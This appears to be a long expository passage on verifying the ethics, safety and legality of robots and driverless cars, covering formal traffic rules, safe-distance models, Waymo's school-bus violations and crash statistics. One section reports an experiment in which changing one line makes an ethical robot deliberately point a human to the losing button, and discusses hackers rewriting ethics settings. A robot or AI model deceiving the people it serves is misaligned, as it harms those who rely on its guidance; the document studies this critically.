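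"Do no harm" takes more work to check because harm can have several causes. Suppose a robot leaves two taps running, and either one would flood the room. Removing one of these actions from the plan still results in a flood, so the program has to remove both to show that the robot caused it. In general, the program may have to try every combination of actions. A plan with 20 actions has over a million combinations, and no known method avoids this search in every case.

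Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are thought to be even harder to check, because the program has to compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done, including much longer plans. These are worst cases, and many short plans will be quick to judge. Winfield's robot kept the problem small by considering only 30 moves and looking one move ahead, which took half a second. Looking two moves ahead would mean checking 30 × 30 = 900 sequences, which would take about 15 seconds, and by then the person would probably have fallen into the hole.

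However, judging actions one at a time can give the wrong answer. Lindner and colleagues note that a utilitarian robot that did this could never accept a small loss now for a larger benefit later. They also point out that the aircraft's ranking does not distinguish between causing harm and using it as a means. Many people think that distinction matters, which is why they would pull the lever in the trolley problem but not push the man.

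### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, object that the ability to prevent harm is also the ability to cause it. Their example is the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They built a simple version with two NAO robots and two buttons on the floor, a winning button and a losing one. One robot plays the human and does not know which button wins. The other robot knows, and it can walk to either button, point at either one, or do nothing.

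The helper predicts where it and the human would end up after each of these five actions. It gives each of them a score, which is close to 1 for ending up well away from the wrong button and about 0.08 for ending up on it. It then chooses the action with the highest value, and a single line of code defines that value:

| Value the robot maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| the human's score | points to the right button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
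| its own score | goes to the right button itself, even if it blocks the human |
| minus the human's score | points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the right one |

In the third version, the robot deceives the human without gaining anything. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is "hardly surprising", since all three versions use the same predictions. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or support engineers who choose bad settings, and above all about hackers, who might change the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

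This conclusion is stronger than the one in a preprint of the same paper two years earlier, in which Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still supported ethical robots and asked for laws and oversight to prevent misuse. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), a group of philosophers and engineers that included Winfield, regard criminal misuse as a danger that AI shares with all technology. They also see an advantage in explicit ethical rules, because people can verify them before anyone uses the robot.

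The experiment supports the claim that a robot with ethical rules is easy to corrupt, but not the conclusion that robots would be safer without them. All three versions had the same ethical machinery, so the experiment did not compare them with a robot that lacked it. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack ordinary driverless cars too, but argue that those are far harder to turn into weapons. This is doubtful, because any driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid hitting them. Someone who can rewrite its software could use those predictions to hit people, even if the car had no separate ethical rules.

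Verification would catch an accidental reversal if the company repeated its checks after every change, because a checker would quickly find a counterexample to "the robot never points to the wrong button" in the third version. Verification would not help if a hacker changed the robot after the checks, or if the manufacturer never ran them.

For those cases, Vanderelst and Winfield consider encrypting the rules or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, though they expect determined hackers to steal the keys. If the confirmation fails, their 2016 version would disable the robot, while their 2018 version would disable only its ethical rules and let it keep operating. Disabling the whole robot is safe for one that helps with a shell game, but not for an aircraft in flight.

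## How is the law turned into conditions a robot can be checked against?

Legislators have already settled many of the questions that the designers of ethical robots had to settle for themselves. For example, traffic law requires a driverless car to stop for a school bus. But legislators write for people, who can recognise a school bus and have a rough idea of what "a safe distance" means. Before engineers can check a car against the law, they have to specify how to recognise a school bus and what counts as a safe distance. Most of the research concerns traffic law.

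### From the German traffic code to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German motorway rules in four steps. Their rule about following distance shows how the steps work:

1. They collect the legal sources. Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation covers following distance, and so does the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic laws. For other rules they also use court decisions and a legal commentary.
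2. They restate the rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers can check it. The car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if those vehicles suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a fixed time to restore it. Section 4(1) also restricts braking without a reason, which becomes a separate rule.
3. They break the restated rule into predicates, which are statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false from positions, speeds and a map. For example, "in front" is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. "Cuts in" is true if the other vehicle overlaps two lanes, one of them the car's, and is heading towards the car's path.
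4. They combine the predicates into a temporal-logic formula.

With a recovery time of three seconds, the formula is

`G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cuts_in ∧ P ¬cuts_in) → safe_distance )`

O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds" and P means "at the previous moment". A vehicle that is cutting in now but wasn't a moment ago has just begun to cut in. The whole formula means "whenever a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin cutting in during the last three seconds, the car is at a safe distance from it".

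The car's three-second recovery time starts when the other vehicle first overlaps the lane, so it would run out before a lorry that takes four seconds to merge had finished merging. A lawyer might well think this unfair to the car. The problem is easier to notice in the formula than in the German text.

A runtime monitor can then evaluate the formula on any recording of traffic, whether a person or software was driving. The team checked more than 2,500 vehicles this way, each over several seconds. Most were driven by people and filmed on German motorways.

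| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 99.79% |
| All of the rules | 36.56% |

Nobody stopped, reversed or had to clear a lane for an ambulance, so everyone obeyed the rules about those.

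Almost every offender broke only one rule. The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% broke at least one, so fewer than 2% broke more than one. This may be because drivers stuck close behind another car can't speed.

If nearly two thirds of drivers break the formal rules within seconds, a car that always obeys them will drive differently from the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble, because a computer reacts faster and can safely follow others closely. They later extended the work from motorways to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

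### How far is a safe distance?

The predicate "safe distance" still needs a number. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate it much as engineers calculate the separation distance for a factory robot. They add the distance the following car covers while reacting to its braking distance, and subtract the braking distance of the car in front. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very hard braking by both cars, at 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. If both drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the safe distance is

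20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 10) − 20²/(2 × 10.5) = 6 + 20 − 19 = 7 metres.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a better-known model, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It assumes a less favourable case, in which the follower speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only gently, while the leader brakes hard. The minimum distance is

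d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b) − w²/(2·B)

where v is the follower's speed, w the leader's speed, ρ the reaction time, a the follower's greatest acceleration, b its gentle braking and B the leader's hard braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s²:

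- While reacting, the follower covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The leader stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but this also rules out a collision on the way if the cars start apart. Because the leader brakes harder than the follower, once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until the follower stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

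Both formulas are sound, but for the same legal duty at the same speed, one gives a safe distance of 7 metres and the other 40. These distances put the follower a third of a second and two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Most of the difference comes from how hard the follower is assumed to brake. If the follower in the RSS example also braked at 8 m/s², its safe distance would fall from 40 metres to about 13.

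A practical drawback of the longer distance is that other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for the danger, but the car behind has to brake until the gap is safe again. In heavy traffic, that could happen repeatedly. Neither distance binds a court, which could still find a driverless car at fault for following at 7 metres on a wet road.

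### Vague words, and why lawyers like them

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which formalizes German rules for dual carriageways, describes traffic rules as often "fuzzy and subject to interpretation". Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues write in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) that legislators choose terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" on purpose, so that a rule can fit circumstances they did not foresee. Maierhofer and colleagues add that rules are also vague because courts often have to judge a case with little evidence. They think precise rules make sense for a driverless car because it records everything around it.

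They therefore replace vague terms with numbers, which they describe as user-defined:

| Legal idea | Number |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly, on an open road | slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Only slightly faster than the traffic to the left | less than 20 km/h faster |
| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Holding up traffic | at least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |

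These numbers are reasonable guesses, but each sets an exact cutoff that the law doesn't have. For example, congestion requires at least three crawling vehicles ahead, and some of the exceptions depend on whether there is congestion. The numbers can also be too lenient. A car doing 80 km/h on a clear motorway with a limit of 130 would not count as holding anyone up, even though it would probably be delaying the drivers behind it.

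"Due care" is harder because no single quantity measures it. If a ball rolls into the road outside a school, a careful driver slows down in case a child follows, even if no child is visible and the car is under the speed limit. Engineers can add rules for balls and ice-cream vans, but a court can always ask what a careful driver would have done in a situation nobody listed. A proof that a car obeys every formula therefore shows only that it meets the conditions its engineers and their lawyers agreed on. This is useful evidence of due care, but a judge could still find that due care was lacking.

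### Exceptions and clashes

Zin and colleagues collected twenty rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to cross a solid white line. Another allows it if the line marks the edge of the carriageway. A third forbids crossing the left-hand edge line to park on the verge. A program that gave all three equal weight would classify crossing the left-hand edge line to park as both allowed and forbidden. Lawyers avoid the contradiction by letting the more specific rule prevail, but someone has to specify in the program which rule that is.

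Other exceptions are not clearly defined. One of the twenty rules allows a driver to cross the line "only in exceptional cases" without listing them. Another excludes only one case, crossing the line to identify an offender whose offence did no harm.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding clashes between traffic rules by running the rules' formal models in parallel. SLEEC-TK compares rules in the same way. Engineers can then rank the rules that clash. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that ranked the rules for overtaking in Queensland.

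Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy developed ranking into a general method in 2019. Their "rulebook" is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule scores every possible manoeuvre by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The car compares two manoeuvres on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties.

Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a car on a road with a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car has three options:

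| Option | Collision | Too close to the lorry | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a tow truck | none | 0 m | 0 s | 30 minutes |
| Squeeze past inside the line | none | 0.4 m | 0 s | 5 s |
| Cross the line | none | 0 m | 4 s | 5 s |

If the columns are in order of priority from left to right, the car waits for half an hour, because no delay can outweigh even a second over the line. If avoiding delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car goes round the lorry, but it would also cross a solid line to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. Most people want the car to cross after a sensible wait. Engineers can get this by adding a higher-ranked rule against blocking the road for more than, say, two minutes, which sets a numerical threshold for "exceptional cases".

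A rulebook can leave two rules unranked if the law does not settle which matters more. Waiting and crossing would then be incomparable, and the car would need some other way to choose. A rulebook improves on the method used for the pilotless aircraft, which ranked plans by their most serious concern, because it measures how far a manoeuvre breaks each rule, so spending one second over the line ranks as better than spending four.

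### Language models as translators

Translating a traffic code by hand is slow, and every country has its own. By November 2026, language models had become the most common tool for translating plain language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In 2025, Zin and other researchers used language models to translate traffic law into Prolog, a logic programming language, but people first had to resolve ambiguities and add context missing from the rules.

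In a 2026 paper, Zin and colleagues tried to do without that help. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the twenty rules about the white line and asked it to work in four stages. One rule, for example, forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The model first identifies who must not do what, and under what conditions. It then describes the scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates traffic going in opposite directions. Next, it writes the Prolog rule with a short explanation, and finally it puts everything into a standard format for people to review.

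The researchers judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. When they only gave the model examples of translated rules and asked for Prolog, they judged 12 correct. When they also rewrote the rules in more regular English, the number fell to 11.

The difference between 15 and 12 is too small to show that the four stages help. They fixed four translations that the simpler method got wrong and got one wrong that it had right, which could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. All three methods failed on the same three rules, two of which are not instructions to a driver. One of those two allows a pedestrian crossing the road to trust that no car will come from the left in the oncoming lane.

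Some translations that counted as correct still can't run in a car. Given a rule about keeping a safe distance, the model tended to write a `safe_distance` predicate without defining it, so engineers would still have to decide whether it means 7 metres or 40. Its rules also lacked a consistent order of priority, so some still conflicted. Prolog has no built-in way to represent time, and the model tended to turn a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" into a plain prohibition, losing the "until" condition that is important in rules about school buses.

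### The rules of the air and what a drone believes

Even a perfect translation leaves a further problem, which an earlier project on pilotless aircraft makes clear. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, took three of the British Rules of the Air and checked them on a drone's agent program with AJPF, the model checker for agent programs:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right. The property is "always, if the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right".
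- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The property is "always, if the agent believes that it is turning to navigate, that it is near an aerodrome and that nobody has told it otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is to the right".
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission. The property is "always, if the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance".

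The first two rules clash if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The second formula partly avoids this by covering only turns made to navigate. If the drone is already making such a turn when the other aircraft appears, the formulas still conflict unless the agent stops regarding itself as navigating. AJPF verified both formulas, so presumably either the agent does stop or the simulated sensors never produced that combination. Fisher and colleagues mention that such checks can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

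Every formula is about what the agent believes. If the drone wrongly believes that it has clearance, it can taxi onto a runway without violating the third property. Fisher and colleagues wrote the formulas this way because nobody can model the real world completely. They compare the agent to a person, whom we consider safe for competently making the safest choice possible with the information available. They treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate question that needs other methods.

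That is a sensible standard for a decision, but Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, show that a robot can meet it and still break the law.

### Waymo and the school buses

Under section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, a driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped for children and is showing its stop signal must stop before reaching it. The driver may go on only when the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them past, or the signal goes off. This applies in both directions unless something physically divides the road, and a turning lane in the middle does not count. As a formula, with U for "until", the rule is

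`G( bus_stopped ∧ signal_on ∧ undivided → (¬pass U (bus_moves ∨ waved_on ∨ ¬signal_on)) )`

An engineer could write this in a few minutes. It has no vague terms, and almost nobody disputes its purpose.

In November 2025, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the 19, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

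Waymo updated its software again on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 cars with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 10 December. It had found a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district's head of transport told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign. They often met the formula's duty to stop but not its "until" condition, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed them.

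The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused because it believed its updated software already handled buses better than human drivers do. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's wording suggests more than it claims. People do break this law, and cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But we can't use that total to tell whether Waymo's cars do better without knowing how often they meet a stopped bus. A good record also doesn't excuse a violation, since a driver who has stopped for a thousand buses still gets a ticket for passing the next one.

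The violations continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

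The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars on request: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. By then six vehicles had passed the bus, without a crash. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant got it wrong.

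The car already had the rule and correctly queried the only value it was missing, whether `signal_on` was true. The answer led it to believe that the signal was off, and the rule allows a car with that belief to drive on. Its decision would pass a check of the kind Fisher and colleagues describe.

Engineers can make a car more cautious when it is unsure. The rule "If the car believes that the signal is on, it does not pass" lets an unsure car go ahead, while "Unless the car believes that the signal is off, it does not pass" makes it wait. The second version is clearly better here, because waiting takes less than a minute and going could kill a child. It would not have helped on 12 January, because by then the car was no longer unsure. To handle that case, the car would need two independent signs that the signal is off, such as the assistant's answer and its own cameras, and would stay where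 it was if they disagreed. This would sometimes leave a car waiting for an empty parked bus, which is a fairly small nuisance.

Austin had counted 23 violations by late January, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. It has kept the total confidential, but the total may be well above Austin's count. Austin had already counted 16 violations by 18 November 2025 and added only seven by late January. If NHTSA's total includes those 16, it must also include roughly as many later ones.

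Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March". This is encouraging if the cars now stop, but a car can break the law without getting a citation. School buses also hardly run in the summer, so the cars had fewer chances to offend during the eight months than it seems. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and NHTSA could still close it or demand another recall.

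### Closed roads

"Do not drive on a closed road" is an even simpler rule, but Waymo has also had trouble with its condition, that the road is closed. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The company, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

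A map can't show that a road closed an hour ago, so the car has to infer it from cones, signs and the behaviour of other drivers, which vary from site to site. A line of slow patrol cars is even harder to recognise, because it looks much like ordinary slow traffic, which a car may legally overtake.

### Who gets the ticket?

Traffic law assumes that someone is driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite. Under a law California had already passed, police can send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" from July 2026. Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for traffic offences, whether or not anyone is on board. This made Waymo responsible on 12 January, even though an assistant in Michigan had given the wrong answer.

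Austin's cameras photograph the vehicle rather than the driver, so the district could ticket Waymo much as it does anyone else. At $300 per ticket, all 23 violations would come to $6,900, which is unlikely to change how a company designs its cars. Recalls and the loss of permission to use freeways cost far more.

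## Can safety, ethics and legality be measured?

A traffic court decides whether a driver broke the law, but a hospital choosing between two robots also wants to know how often each one will hit somebody and whether one robot's failures are worse than the other's. Engineers can calculate such numbers for safety from a model or estimate them from a robot's record. It is less clear what a number would measure for ethics and law.

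### Calculating the chance of a collision

Sensors sometimes miss people, so an engineer can't prove that the hospital's meal robot will never hit anyone. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a collision is instead. The engineer builds a Markov model, which gives a probability for each step from one state to the next, and a tool such as PRISM or Storm works out the chance of reaching a particular state. The property "the chance of a collision is at most 0.01" becomes

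`P≤0.01 [ F collision ]`

where F means "eventually".

Suppose someone is in the robot's way on 1 trip in 10, the sensor misses 1 person in 1,000, and the robot hits everyone it misses. The tool PRISM works backwards from the collision. Once a person is in the way, the chance of hitting them is 0.001, so at the start of the trip it is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. PRISM solves equations of this kind for models with millions of states.

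If the chance of a collision is 0.0001 per trip, a single trip is well within the limit of 0.01. But the chance of at least one collision reaches about 1% after 100 trips and about 9.5% after 1,000 (1 − 0.9999^1000). If the robot operated forever, a collision would be certain. The property therefore needs a period, such as "within 1,000 trips", before anyone can tell whether 0.01 is strict or lenient.

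The result is only as accurate as the inputs. If the sensor actually misses 2 people in 1,000, the chance of a collision in 1,000 trips rises to 18%. PRISM calculates the probability correctly for either miss rate, but it can't check which rate is right.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose the sensor misses people only when its lens is dirty, which happens on 1 day in 1,000, and that it then misses everyone all day. The average miss rate is the same. At 20 trips a day, 1,000 trips take 50 days, and the chance of at least one collision falls to about 4%. But a day with a dirty lens brings two collisions on average, so the robot hits just as many people in the long run, although a hospital that looked only at the property would judge it safer.

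### Learning the input numbers

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, replace single input numbers with ranges and update them while the robot works. For events that happen fairly often, such as a failed attempt at a task, they start with a guess at the rate, λ₀, and decide how many hours of observation, t₀, the guess is worth. After n failures in t hours, the new estimate is

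(λ₀t₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Experts often disagree, so the guess can be a range. Suppose the guesses run from 1 to 3 failures per 100 hours, each given the same weight as 100 hours of observation, and the robot then fails 6 times in 300 hours. The lowest guess gives (1 + 6)/400 and the highest gives (3 + 6)/400, so the range narrows to between 1.75 and 2.25 failures per 100 hours. The model checker then calculates a range for the property.

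Catastrophic failures need different treatment because the robot may never have had one. Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for rough beliefs about the failure rate, such as being 88% sure that it is below one level and 10% sure that it lies between that level and a higher one. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs. The method finds the highest and lowest failure rates that any of them would predict after the robot has run for a certain time without a catastrophe.

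They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans off marine growth with a water jet. The robot has to keep the chance of catastrophic damage, to itself or a chain, at or below 5%, and its expected energy use within what it has left. Among the plans that satisfy both limits, it picks one that cleans the most chains. At the third of six chains, all eight possible plans were acceptable. After one failed cleaning attempt, seven were still acceptable, and after two, only five. The third attempt succeeded.

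The method makes the robot more cautious as evidence of trouble builds up, which a fixed failure rate would not do. People still choose the 5% limit. It may suit a robot working far from people, but over 20 missions it allows a 64% chance of catastrophic damage.

### How many trips without an accident?

Engineers can also set the model aside and look at the robot's record. If the robot fails on each trip with probability p, independently of other trips, the chance of n trips in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When this chance is 5% or less and the robot has nevertheless managed n clean trips, its failure rate is below p with 95% confidence. The number of trips needed is

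n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

To show that the meal robot hits someone on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 trips without a collision, which takes about 20 months at 50 trips a day. If one collision occurs, the hospital needs about 47,000 trips in total. A robot that hits someone on exactly 1 trip in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a collision, but even a robot ten times safer will fail the test about a quarter of the time.

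Zhao and colleagues seem to need much less evidence. With the beliefs in their simulation, t hours without catastrophic damage lower the highest estimate of the damage rate to roughly 0.008/t, whereas the rule above excludes only rates over 3/t. Part of the gap arises because 0.008/t is an average over the experts' beliefs while 3/t is an upper limit, but most of it arises because the experts were 98% sure before the robot started that the rate was tiny. The estimate could be far too low if they were wrong.

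*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free calculation to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

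RAND, Mobileye and Volvo have all published estimates that it would take billions of miles of driving to show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that these estimates use an approximation that is inaccurate when there are only a few fatal crashes, which matters most for a very safe fleet. An exact calculation would show with 95% confidence that a fleet with no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles has a lower death rate than human drivers.

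### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. But that distance applies only if there are no deaths, and one death raises it to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison.

Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare rates. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had about 180 such crashes; at the human rate, they would have had more than 1,000. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, against an expected 58 or so, and both differences are too large to be due to chance.

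They could still come from an unfair comparison. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even very minor bumps, whereas people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that crashes per mile can be compared fairly only if the roads and driving conditions also match. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), handled these problems differently. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

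| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Adjustment for unreported crashes | raises the human rate | drops Waymo's minor crashes |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two human rates differ by a factor of 2.5, partly because Waymo also weights its figure towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters particularly in San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71 according to Waymo but 1.27 according to IIHS, which used the whole urban area. Comparing Waymo's higher figure for its own cars with the lower human figure is unfair to Waymo, but still gives 55% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS result is based on only 14 injury crashes, so its margin of error runs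 from 68% to 89% fewer.

Results for a single city can be much less reliable. IIHS found that Waymo's cars in Austin had 3% more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on two crashes, and with one fewer it would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

There is strong evidence that, on the city streets they have used, Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than the average driver does. The comparison excludes freeways and doesn't show how the cars perform in snow, since these cities get hardly any. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors do not publish how many miles their cars drive, so the comparison can't be extended to them.

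A recent fault would also be slow to show up in the total, because the calculation combines every version of Waymo's software, although most of the miles are recent. Since the start of 2025, the cars have averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month. If an update had doubled the rate of injury crashes throughout June 2026, it would have caused about eight extra crashes and lowered the headline figure from 82% to 81%. To approve each new version, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

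### Better than which driver?

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo also tests its cars against an imagined driver who is sober and always watching the road. It can't calculate this driver's crash rate per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Phil Koopman, the specialist who criticised Waymo's claims about school buses, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*.

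The two standards suit different decisions. A city that wants fewer injuries next year should compare the cars with its current drivers, whereas a court judging one crash will want to know what a careful driver would have done.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. This benefits the public if the cars replace other traffic, but it is not evidence of better driving. Empty cars probably don't explain most of the difference, since Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, and airbags work in empty cars too.

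In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that people care about negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another, as well as the net failure rate. A fleet could reduce total injuries while hitting more cyclists. Waymo's own figures suggest that this hasn't happened, with 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. The IIHS sample had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm or contradict this. Negligent driving is harder to find in crash data because it may not cause a crash, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin without hitting anyone.

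### Scores for harm

Researchers can count crashes, but lost privacy or dignity has no comparable unit, so designers often assign scores. In the e-puck experiments, a safe outcome scored 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. These scores put the outcomes in a sensible order, as 0, 1 and 100 also would, but nothing establishes that a fall is two and a half times as bad as a collision.

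This does no harm while a robot only picks the option with the lowest score, but once a program adds scores up, the gaps between them matter. If a fall scores 10 and a collision scores 4, three collisions total 12 and count as worse than one fall. If a collision scored 3, they would total 9 and count as better. The same problem arises with risk. A 30% chance of a fall scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot would choose it over a certain collision at 4. If a fall scored 20, that chance would score 6 and the robot would choose the collision.

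Adding up different kinds of harm also requires weights. Suppose someone in a care home has been in the bathroom for an unusually long time and doesn't answer. The robot can go in, or wait outside and call a carer. The designers score the harm to privacy and the risk to health:

| Option | Privacy | Health | Total with equal weights | Total if health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
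| Wait and call a carer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Waiting is better if health and privacy have equal weight, but going in is better if health counts double. The ranking reverses when health has more than 5/3 the weight of privacy, and few people could say whether their own values lie above or below that ratio.

The scale used to score harms is easier to overlook than the weights, which people can at least argue about openly. Suppose another team agrees that waiting is riskier to health than going in and gives both concerns equal weight, but scores the health risk of waiting as 9 rather than 4. Its total for waiting is then 10, so its robot goes in, while the first team's robot waits.

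Economists give the gaps between scores a meaning by asking people about gambles. If someone considers a slow collision that is sure to happen as bad as a 40% chance of falling into the hole, then 4 for the collision and 10 for the fall are the right scores for that person. This method measures preferences, which differ between people, rather than the harm itself. The questions also become very odd for a care robot. Most people would struggle to say what chance of a broken hip is as bad as a stranger seeing them undressed.

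### Priorities and limits

Ranking the concerns in strict order of priority, as in the rulebooks for driverless cars, avoids these calculations because the designers need to agree only on the order. But even the smallest difference in the top concern then outweighs any difference in the others.

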